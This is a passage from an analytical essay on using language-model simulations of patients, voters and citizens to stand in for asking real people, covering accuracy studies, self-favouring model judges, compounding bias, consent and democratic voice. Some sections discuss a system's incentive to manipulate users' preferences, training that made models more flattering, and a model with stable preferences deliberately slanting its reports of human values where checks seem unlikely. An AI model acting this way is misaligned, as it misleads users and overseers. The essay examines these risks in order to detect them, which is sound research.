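The Korean study couldn't compare individuals, but Wali and Tayyab could match each simulated voter to the real one. When both changed an answer about the other party, GPT-5.1's simulated voter moved in the opposite direction from the real one about 53% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. But the simulated voters had only read briefings, while the real ones had also talked to each other. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) put both people and their simulations through a discussion. In 697 groups of four, 2,788 Americans discussed controversial topics, chatting for a few minutes with each of the other three members, and gave their private opinions before and after. Each person's digital twin then started from that person's demographics, first opinion, reasons and first public post.

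The twins agreed with each other too readily. The typical spread of private opinions within a group, measured as a standard deviation on a six-point scale, shrank by 0.10 among real people and by 0.34 among twins built with Llama 3.1 8B. Both people and twins tended to move towards their partner's view, but the twins moved too far. One real participant distrusted the mainstream news media at the start and still did at the end, while that participant's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

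Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions changed the shrinkage to 0.06, much closer to the human figure. This supports Leike's idea of recording real deliberation and training on it, even with a small and now dated model. The model still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions changed, but they were smaller. A simulated group can also end with the right spread of opinions while the wrong members hold them.

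Simulated groups agree too often even when there is a correct answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human groups' attempts at a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's real first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups and 96% when the same model used its reasoning mode. After Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 99% of the reasoning-agent groups still agreed, but 74% of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

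Shao's study used a logic puzzle, not a dispute about values, and its main results come from one DeepSeek model. Still, a hospital that saw nine in ten simulated groups settle on the same default might conclude that patients would accept it after discussion. If real patients behaved like the people in this study, about half of the groups would still be divided.

The person's real starting opinion seems to matter more than anything else in the prompt. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. When given a person's first answer, five of the six models showed no clear bias towards either side. Their predictions of the second answer were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale.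 All six failed when they had to guess the first answer from demographics and personality.

Even when they started from the right opinion, the models changed it too often and by too little. Real people usually kept their view, but those who changed it tended to move further. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. In a similar experiment with 341 people, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that digital twins gave way to others' opinions more easily than the people they simulated.

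Pohl and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for long simulations. A researcher can supply real opinions for the first round, but the second round starts from the model's own predictions, and the errors may build up. So asking people once at the beginning doesn't make a long simulated discussion reliable.

No study seems to have put simulated individuals through the same several days of deliberation as the real people, with experts and time to reflect. The evidence from shorter discussions is poor enough that a simulated minipublic shouldn't settle the hospital's default, but it could help prepare a real one. The agents in Jang and colleagues' debates nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides, so a hospital could use them to draft a list of arguments for patients to consider. Nobody has yet checked how many arguments that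 matter to real people such a list would miss.

Patients could also talk to the model themselves. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied 4,088 conversations about policy between real people and language models. On questions from America in One Room, opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People's views spread slightly further apart, whereas they had moved closer together at the original event. A patient who discusses the question with a chatbot still casts her own vote, but she may reach a different view than she would have with other patients.

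## Is it circular to let a model predict the values it will be aligned to?

If a chatbot changes a patient's opinion and a simulation then predicts the new opinion correctly, the prediction is weak evidence that her assistant fits her values, because it may only show that the chatbot was persuasive. This is one form of *circularity*, the fault of using predictions that already reflect an AI's values to check or set those values.

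Predicting someone's values isn't circular in itself. If a nurse correctly guesses that a patient wants the gentle version, the guess is right however the nurse arrived at it. But "circularity" can refer to at least four faults. A model can fill gaps in what it knows about a patient with its own opinions. One model can play the patient, train the assistant and grade the result. An assistant that acts on predictions can change what the patient prefers. And the method depends on a model that reports people's values honestly. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

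### Filling gaps with the model's own opinions

A language model will answer as a person even when the prompt includes almost no information about them. Jang and colleagues removed details from their invented Korean citizens step by step. One question was whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties or start with voluntary efforts. In the real survey, 54% chose penalties. Among the simulated citizens, 43% did with full profiles, 38% with demographics alone, and 16% when the prompt described the person only as a Korean citizen. When the prompt described no person, 18% of the answers favored penalties.

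On seven of the eight questions, the "Korean citizen" prompt and the prompt that described no person gave results within two points of each other. With so little information, the model gave its own default answer as if it were a Korean citizen's.

A longer profile replaces the default, but not necessarily with the person's own view. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 simulated individuals, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The correlation was 0.28 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 with GPT-5-mini. A statistical estimate of the average answer among people with the same profile reached 0.44. So the profiles contained too little information to predict anyone well, and the models didn't make full use of it. The simulations' answers correlated much more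 strongly with the average for the profile (0.59 and 0.55) than with the individual's answers.

The models still gave definite answers when they had less information. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the prompt, the next most influential one became the main influence on 13 of the 15 questions. Each model also shifted its answers by its own amount, whatever the profile contained. If an assistant knows only a patient's age and job, it will probably give an answer typical of that age and job, shifted by the model's usual amount, and the answer won't show how little information it is based on.

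The gap is widest when the question is what would be good for a person, because no record of past answers settles that. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared two ways of voting on someone's behalf, using an old distinction from political theory. A *delegate* votes as the person would. A *trustee* votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest. As a delegate, the model read a voter's biography and predicted a yes or no. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well each vote would serve that person, in one version for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores:

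U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

A low α gives the near future most of the weight, and an α of 1 counts all 30 years equally. Suppose the model scores "yes" at 40 for the first two periods and 70 for the other four, and "no" at 55 throughout. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 330. With α at 0.2, "no" wins by about 69 to 51. The voter's biography may inform the scores for the first few years, but the later scores, which decide the vote when α is 1, come mostly from the model's own predictions about which policies work out well.

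The researchers also asked each model for its own position, with no voter in the prompt. The table shows how often the votes matched that position on contested policies, such as immigration and universal healthcare, when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

| Voter profiles | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic | 92% | 86% |
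| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models moved towards their own positions overall. Agreement with those positions rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The gap between Republican and Democratic profiles shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustee was also much worse at telling voters apart.

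This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a policy can serve people who oppose it. On topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, most of the models' trustee votes also moved towards the experts. But every model's own position already matched the experts' on those topics, so the experiment can't show whether a model worked out what was good for each voter or defaulted to its own position.

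GPT-4o also wrote the biographies of all 100 voters, so the study included no real Republicans who could object. It shows what these now dated models did with a profile, but doesn't measure how badly they would represent actual voters.

The best reply to this problem is to limit the model to delegate questions and give it some of the person's own answers. In tests by He and colleagues, using an annotator's own past judgments helped most with four to eight examples, few enough to ask of a patient. But even when the Stanford simulations had an interview and a survey to draw on, more than half of their wrong answers were the generic ones the model gives by default.

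A hospital could check for this by running the model once with the patient's record and once without it. If both runs recommend the blunt version, the record may not have affected the recommendation, and the assistant has good reason to ask her.

### One model as user, teacher and judge

Suppose a language model invents patients, chooses between replies on their behalf, and then role-plays the same patients to rate the assistant trained on those choices. A high rating would show that the assistant had learned what the model rewards, but it would provide very little evidence about what real patients want.

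*COPE* (2026), a method for adapting an assistant over 51 successive interactions, uses simulated users both to give feedback and to judge the replies. The questions and grading criteria come from a fixed set that people had inspected, so new preferences can't appear partway through. The paper leaves tests with real users to later work because they would be costly and need privacy protection.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole population's values. They drew citizen profiles from US census data, had language models simulate an assembly of those citizens, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is good evidence that training can change a model's stated preferences. But no real citizen gave an opinion, so the result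 doesn't show that the new preferences are closer to the public's. The study of digital representatives had a milder version of this weakness, because language models scored its outcomes.

The arrangement would matter less if models judged impartially. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each wrote 30,000 replies, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set. Both large models then judged the two students' answers against each other. The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins half its comparisons on average across the two judges, a score of 23.6% means it wins about 62% with its teacher judging and 38% with the other model.

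| Link between the student's training data and its judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model descended from the judge wrote the data | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series wrote it | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series of the same family | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of replies | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to how most of the proposals use synthetic feedback, and the effect there is fairly small. It also varied by model, and the score was about zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers. But the bias was larger on subjective questions than on ones with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and how to tell someone they have cancer is a highly subjective question.

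The judges could identify their students' answers no better than chance, so their bias didn't come from recognising them. Style seems to explain much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage between GPT and Gemini roughly halved, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style may also be why changing the judge's instructions didn't help, whereas correcting its scores with a held-out set cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

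A model judge might favor answers from its own family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) largely rules out this explanation. The study collected 9,312 judgments from models in four families, which judged one another's answers but never their own. Comparing how a judge treats its own family and other families mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). The study instead took each family's answers and compared how much that family's judge and the other judges supported them. All four families then showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

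The bias remained after controlling for which answer human annotators preferred. Judges also assigned about twice the probability per word to answers from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A judge seems to favor text that it would have been likely to generate.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These are all older models, but GPT-6-sol showed the same problem. It scored the reasoning in its own simulated debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two judges from other companies gave the same reasoning 1.95, so Jang and colleagues didn't use it as a judge.

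Results depend on the simulated user as well as the judge. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), one customer-service agent's success rate changed by nearly nine points when the researchers switched the model playing the customer from one version of Claude Sonnet to another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. A frightened patient may tell her assistant less, complain more, and rate it lower than a simulation of her would.

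Using a judge from another company removes much of the favouritism, but less of any bias the companies' models share. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the more capable models ranked the outcomes more alike, perhaps because they learned from overlapping data. A better safeguard is to pick the judge by testing it against people's ratings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared five candidate judges with human ratings of the same conversations and checked whether each judge favoured its own answers. This lets researchers check the judge's work, but somebody has to collect the human ratings first.

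### When each round learns from the last

Errors can also build up if a developer uses last year's system to produce this year's feedback. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that 60% of patients want the blunt version, and a hospital updates its estimate of this figure every year. A share *a* of the answers comes from real patients. The rest come from simulations that start from last year's estimate and shift it by a bias *b*. If *v* is the true figure, the new estimate is

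new estimate = a × v + (1 − a) × (last estimate + b)

The estimate stops changing when the new one equals the last one. Solving for that point gives

final estimate = v + b(1 − a)/a

Suppose a fifth of the answers are real and the bias is 3 points towards bluntness. If the hospital starts with the correct figure, its estimate is 62.4% after one round, 68.1% after five, and 70.7% after ten. It settles at 72%, which is 12 points too high, or four times the 3-point bias. The final error would be 3 points if half the answers were real, and 27 points if only a tenth were.

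Adding simulated patients doesn't reduce the error, because they all share it. The error grows only because each year's simulation starts from the previous estimate. If the hospital rebuilt its simulations every year from patients' own records and the bias stayed at 3 points, the error would stay at 2.4 points, its level after the first round.

Real systems won't follow this formula exactly, because their biases may shrink, change direction or partly cancel. But a model's default opinions are the kind of bias that would push in the same direction every year, and a hospital that used the same model to grade the result might never notice.

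### Predictions that change people's preferences

The illustration assumes that 60% of patients keep wanting bluntness whatever the assistant does. Suppose instead that an assistant predicts a patient prefers gentle summaries and always writes them. She gets used to them and never finds out whether she could have coped with the numbers. Asked a year later, she says she likes gentle summaries. Her answer is sincere, but the prediction was correct partly because the assistant acted on it.

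Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when a system would have an incentive to change people's preferences. Ordinary training assumes that preferences are fixed. Their mathematical model lets a person's preferences depend on what the system has done so far, so the same action can get a different score later.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first and scores this at −100, but once he believes them, he scores each further one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. If the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible sets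 of preferences, where the change can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than it ever could before, its best strategy over a long enough period is to bring the change about.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve this, because it can hold people to views they would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging a habit of thought that its user once endorsed. Asking again later may not help either. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him a believer, and each time he is asked, he will say this is what he wants.

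The researchers compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for and found a flaw in each. Some reward the system for manipulating the person. The most cautious allows a plan only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system, which in examples like Bob's prevents the system from doing anything. These examples are simple and constructed, so they show that an incentive to manipulate can exist, but not how strong it is in any product.

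Experiments show that conversations with chatbots change opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, some participants discussed policy with a chatbot and others discussed travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade anyone, but 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

Half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, including whether companies should standardise or personalise them. Answers on these topics moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, more than answers to general political questions. Part of this movement is because people often answer inconsistently when asked twice, but the views of people who discussed policy shifted significantly compared with the travel group's. So a model can influence public opinion about how models should behave, and if a developer then surveys the public, the results will partly reflect the model's influence.

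A good reply to this is that influence can be beneficial. On average, opinions in the experiment moved in similar directions to those of participants in deliberative polls on the same proposals, and the travel conversations had no such effect. Perhaps the models mostly gave people relevant information. If so, people's later opinions are better informed and deserve at least as much weight as their earlier ones. However, the match is only a correlation across proposals, and it doesn't show that the two groups changed their minds for the same reasons.

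Longer-term evidence suggests that people's wishes don't change very much. When Kirk and colleagues went back to their participants after two years, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, though they were looking at their earlier words when they answered, which makes it easy to agree. The only wish that had become significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%. Growing use of AI is one of many possible explanations for that rise.

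Real feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour without changing anyone's values. In the same study, training on people's ratings made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated replies with these traits higher. Asking real people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns what serves them.

Influence is hard to detect because it can make the system look more accurate. In the earlier illustration, if patients' preferences also move 5% of the way towards the hospital's current estimate each year, the gap between the estimate and what patients say settles at 9.6 points instead of 12. But their preferences keep shifting, and after 20 years about 68% of patients want the blunt version, up from 60%.

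To find out whether the assistant influences what patients want, the hospital could record their preferences before they first use it, or switch off its predictions for a random selection of users in low-stakes matters, such as how it words appointment reminders. If preferences differ with and without the predictions, the assistant is influencing them. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, as a departure from how the person would have changed without the system. The comparison doesn't show whether a patient's earlier or later preference should count, and people will disagree about that.

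### Relying on the model to report values honestly

The faults so far can arise even when a model reports honestly. But a developer who asks a model what people value, and trains the next model on its answers, also relies on the first model to be honest. Honesty is one of the things alignment is supposed to achieve, so the plan is partly circular.

The seriousness of this worry depends largely on whether models have preferences that could affect their reports. Mazeika and colleagues present evidence that they do, in a limited sense. They used part of each model's choices to fit a single ranking of outcomes, then tested whether the ranking predicted the rest. GPT-4o's ranking predicted 92% of its remaining choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models also had stronger preferences against futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. If a model with stable preferences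 were asked to describe the values that will shape its successor, it could in principle slant the description towards its own.

That is still far from showing that any model does so. The choices were answers to hypothetical questions, and such answers may be only weakly related to what a model does elsewhere. On more open-ended questions, the small Llama model picked the option that its fitted ranking placed highest only 37% of the time. The researchers also didn't test whether a model's preferences distort its predictions about a particular person. Ordinary bias explains the errors in Pew's panel and the Stanford study well enough without assuming dishonesty.

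A developer would need to look for ordinary bias and deliberate misreporting in different ways. Ordinary bias should turn up in any fair sample of questions. A model that was misreporting on purpose could answer accurately where a check seemed likely and slant the rest. The best defence is to record all the model's predictions before choosing at random which patients to ask. The model then can't limit its slant to predictions that nobody will check, so a slant that affects many of them will probably show. Comparing its predictions with those of a smaller, simpler model might also help, since the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found were less coherent in smaller models.

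### Does testing on unseen answers break the circle?

A defender of simulation can argue that prediction stops being circular once researchers test it against real answers the model hasn't seen. The Stanford and Columbia studies both did this, which is the main reason to take their results seriously.

The reply answers the objection about self-grading. If real patients supply the test answers and rate the finished assistant, a model can't pass by agreeing with itself. But the test has to match the intended use. The simulated users in Kirk and colleagues' study would have done well on a test of ranking models overall, but badly on a test of picking an individual's favourite. They might be good enough for a company choosing which model to release, but not for an assistant making choices for a particular patient.

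The reply only partly addresses the problem of default opinions. Scoring the model against real answers shows how often it substitutes its own view, and a calibration sample can correct some of that. But the test covers only the questions and groups it includes, and it needs a real answer to compare with. She can tell us which version she would choose, but we have no answer to compare with when the question is which version would be best for her in 20 years. The trustees drifted furthest towards the models' own positions on that kind of question.

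Similarly, a random check after the model's predictions of what patients would choose are fixed will catch a widespread slant in them, whether it comes from dishonesty or something else. But it can't check claims about what patients would want if they were wiser or better informed, so a developer who trains on those claims is still relying on the model's honesty.

This reply fails if the assistant influences people's answers, because the assistant can help to produce an answer that the model has never seen. In the second version of the illustration, the hospital's system looks better on new answers from real patients every time its influence over those patients grows.

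## Does a correct prediction give everything that asking gives?

Suppose all these faults could be fixed, and a patient's simulation always gave the answer she would give, without influencing her. Asking her would then add no information. If everyone somehow knew that the simulation was never wrong, asking her wouldn't be needed as a check either. Anything the simulation still didn't provide would have to come from the act of asking.

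No real simulation is always correct, but assuming that one is helps to separate the objections that better models could resolve from those they couldn't. At least three objections remain under this assumption: predicting someone's consent isn't the same as getting it, a person may have no settled answer to predict, and people have a claim to be heard in decisions that bind them.

### Consent

The argument from consent goes like this:

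1. Some things are acceptable only if the person they affect has agreed to them.
2. Agreeing is something that the person does, such as saying yes or signing a form.
3. A prediction that she would agree, however accurate, isn't something she does.
4. So a correct prediction doesn't make those things acceptable.

In the standard example, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would sign the consent form still has to ask her to sign it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, make a similar point about advance directives, the documents in which people set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a directive is making a choice as well as providing good evidence of what she would choose.

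In medical ethics, the usual view is that adult patients have what *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) calls a "right to be wrong". If an adult who is able to decide refuses a treatment, doctors should respect her refusal even if they know for certain that she will regret it. So a prediction can't override a choice, but it could still stand in for one that nobody has made, which is what simulations are for.

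The argument applies only to matters that need consent. An assistant doesn't need a patient's consent to word an appointment reminder in the style she probably likes. People also disagree about what respecting her autonomy involves. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as making the decision yourself from autonomy as having decisions fit your preferences. A good prediction supports only the second.

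A more general reply is that people let others decide for them all the time. They give power of attorney to a relative, or let a friend order dinner for them, without approving each decision. A patient could authorise her simulation in the same way. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a system that would predict the wishes of patients who can no longer decide. Wherever possible, people would say in advance whether doctors may use it, what information it may draw on, and how much weight its predictions should have relative to their family's views.

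This reply seems right, but it requires asking the person herself at least one question. The simulation can't supply her authorisation, because a prediction that she would authorise it is only another prediction. Earp and colleagues also want their system to predict how patients would like others to decide for them, such as how involved their family should be. Such a prediction could guide doctors, but it couldn't count as the patient's permission.

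Permission for one use also doesn't cover every other use. A patient who lets an assistant write her emails hasn't let it decide how she learns about a tumour. To permit that, she would need to know roughly how often the simulation is wrong and be able to change her mind. Most of the people who helped design agents in Fell's study of household energy wanted similar terms. They would give general consent to later uses of their agent if they were told about each use and could opt out.

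### When doctors can't ask

Medicine has the most developed debate about predicted wishes, because many patients can't answer. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital were unable to make key decisions when they arose. When a patient can't decide, doctors and relatives should follow what she said or wrote beforehand. If she left no instructions, they should do what she would probably have wanted, and if nobody can tell what that is, they should do what would be best for her. Most patients leave no instructions, so relatives often have to guess.

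Relatives guess wrong fairly often. Researchers test them by asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in hypothetical situations, then asking their relatives to predict the answers. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Wilkinson and colleagues mention another study in which relatives predicted whether patients would want to take part in research, and were right only a little more than half the time.

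In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use surveys to estimate what people of a patient's age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values, so Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers.

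Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey-based predictor might indicate that most women like her would want the feeding to stop, while a personalised one, using her own writing, might indicate that she would want it to continue.

Another team has since built a prototype using different machine-learning methods. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives are, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Two of the prototype's developers had earlier criticised the proposal.

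Earp and colleagues also suggest that a predictor based on long interviews might reach about 85%, as the Stanford simulations did in 2024, which would be much better than most relatives. That figure is adjusted for people's own inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the same older model matched 65.6% of answers in the 2026 version of the Stanford study, which is no better than the two thirds that relatives get right. This comparison is rough because the Stanford questions weren't about treatment.

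Some critics say that respecting a patient means deciding for the reasons she would have had, and that a model can't appreciate reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of relatives. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't require her to understand why. This reply is mostly convincing, but the daughter may be passing on something her father told her, whereas a predictor usually has to infer what he would want.

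Testing is a harder problem because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest testing predictors on people who can still decide for themselves, which is how researchers test relatives' predictions. They also recognise that families may defer too readily to a confident prediction, so they want the system to report its uncertainty and people to remain responsible for the decision.

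It's also unclear what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues would have it identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. On this view, if an unconscious patient would have refused intravenous drugs only because of a severe fear of needles, doctors should give her the drugs. If she were awake and able to decide, they would have to accept her refusal, because she has a right to be wrong. The two positions are compatible, since an unconscious patient has made no choice to respect. But even a perfect predictor of this kind would sometimes identify a treatment that the patient would have refused.

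The case for these predictors depends on the patient being unable to answer. A predictor that is right 70% of the time may be better than a relative's guess, and especially useful for patients who have no relatives, but it is no better than asking a patient who is awake and reachable. The medical debate therefore supports simulating people who can't be reached in time, but gives little support to simulating people who are merely busy.

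Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people write directives while they can. They argue that a directive is both better evidence than a prediction and a real decision by the patient. But Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. One possible reason is that people find it hard to say what they would want in a situation they have never been in.

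### When there is no settled answer

People may have no preference about such situations until somebody asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who edited *The Construction of Preference* (2006), ran experiments with pairs of gambles. Many people chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second. If they were reporting a preference they already had, they should have ranked the gambles the same way both times.

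This leads to a second argument:

1. A prediction of someone's preference can be correct only if she has a preference for it to match.
2. On unfamiliar questions, people often have no preference until somebody asks them.
3. So on those questions, there is nothing for a prediction to be correct about until somebody asks.

The patient with the biopsy report had probably never considered how she would like to hear about a tumour. A simulation could still predict the preference she would form if somebody asked her, just as a forecast can be right about tomorrow's weather.

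Her answer can depend on how she is asked. She might want to hear the odds if a nurse explains them with her daughter in the room, but not if she has to tick a box on a form. Even a simulation that always predicted both answers correctly would not settle which one to act on, so somebody would still have to decide.

Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because real questions also have a wording and a setting. But she can object to a leading question, take a day to think, or call her daughter first. In a simulation, the designer makes these choices, and she may never know they were made.

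Sometimes an answer also depends on how others respond to it. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure whose refusal of a transplant attracted wide attention in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. The researchers suggest that being free to refuse may have given her room to reconsider, and that forced treatment might have hardened her opposition. If so, a prediction that she would come to accept the transplant might have been correct only as long as nobody used it to overrule her.

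Still, people in the Stanford study repeated about 80% of their survey answers two weeks later, so many of their views were stable enough to predict. The argument is strongest when a decision is new to the person, as it usually is after a first serious diagnosis.

### Approving your own simulation

Letting a patient inspect, correct and approve her simulation might meet both objections, because she would be giving consent and could form a view in the process. In one proposal from the medical debate, a predictor drafts an advance directive, and the patient edits and approves it while she still can. The directive would then be her own decision, provided she notices the draft's mistakes.

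Fell's study, published in July 2026, suggests that people may not notice. GPT-5 wrote a description of each of the 12 participants from a survey they had completed about their values, personality and home. In an interview scheduled for an hour, participants corrected the description and compared their own answers to three energy scenarios with their agent's. If the answers differed too much, the researcher had the description updated with what the participant had said and ran the test again. Most participants therefore left having seen their agent do well.

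The participants later answered questions on five new scenarios, and their agents answered separately. The participants never saw how the two sets of answers compared, so their high approval of their agents was based on the interview.

The new answers showed errors that no participant could have seen alone. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. The people worried about needing the car urgently, which the interviews hadn't covered. Agents were most accurate on questions where participants mostly agreed with each other, which is where the personal description mattered least.

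Corrections didn't always carry over to new proposals either. One participant opposed social tariffs, which offer cheaper energy to people who struggle with their bills. After this was added to the participant's description, the agent opposed a new proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about the proposal.

A person and their agent can also agree because the person has adopted the agent's view. Several participants called their agent's answer "better" than their own, and some changed their view to match it. This can be useful. One person who had opposed automatic control of appliances realised from the agent's answer that they really objected to control by outsiders.

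In another case, a participant thought that making a social tariff depend on the time of day would encourage people not to sit watching television all day. The agent gave a different answer, stressing how hard some households would find it to change their habits, but the participant then said that the agent had captured everything they would want. They may have liked its answer because it was kinder than their own.

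Fell calls this combination of influences an "overtrust engine". People see a few tests, most of which go well. They also like things they helped to make, read general statements as personal, and prefer answers that make them look good. The study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to build it. It was also small and used one model, and some of the mismatches may come from changes in people's own views. Still, it gives good reason not to treat people's approval of their agents as proof of accuracy.

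A patient who approves her simulation gives it some authority, but she can't judge what she is authorising unless she has seen how well it answers new questions. Fell suggests limiting an agent to matters where tests have shown that it agrees well with the person, and presenting it as an adviser who knows them well instead of as a copy of them.

OpenAI's policy for its own models is closer to the adviser. Since October 2026, its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants them to behave, has treated instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, though models may still use what they know about someone. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare job offers. The model may apply a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets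 the user correct it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

Under rules like these, an assistant can use a prediction to ask a better question. The patient's assistant could tell her that she has previously preferred summaries without figures, and ask whether she wants the same this time. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

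### Being heard

A patient can settle for herself how she hears her results, but a group decision also binds people who disagree with it. That gives rise to a third argument:

1. People have a claim to a say in group decisions that bind them, including a chance to be heard and to contest the result.
2. A simulation can reproduce a person's vote, but this doesn't give the person a say.
3. So a decision made by simulated members denies the real ones something they have a claim to, even if the outcome is the same.

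Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, develop this argument by asking what democracy is for. Democracy affirms citizens' equal standing, gives them control over those who act for them, and lets them take part in public life. It also helps people with conflicting interests live together, lets them change their views by dealing with one another, and pools what they know. Lazar and Manuali argue that even simulated voters that worked well would undermine several of these functions.

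Even when a simulation predicts people's answers correctly, they lose the chance to participate, and nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. They also lose the chance to influence each other. A simulated deliberation might correctly predict that discussion would persuade a patient to accept the majority's view. But she wouldn't have heard the arguments that would have persuaded her, so she would face a rule she still objects to.

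The losing side would also have less reason to accept the result. Suppose patients would vote 60 to 40 for a blunt default, and a simulated vote gives exactly that result. After a real vote, the minority know that they took part and lost. After a simulated one, they can recount the votes, but to confirm that people would have voted that way, they would have to ask everyone, which would amount to holding the real vote. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts have to be simple, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models don't meet these conditions and may never meet them.

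Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a related case about research and AI development. They reviewed 16 papers and products that considered replacing human participants with AI, and 14 gave speed or scale as a reason. Better models might fix some of the faults they describe, such as invented facts and poor imitation of minority views. But they argue that no improvement would restore the power people lose when AI replaces them. Real participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, resist, or report an unethical project to a regulator or the press, and simulations won't do these things for them.

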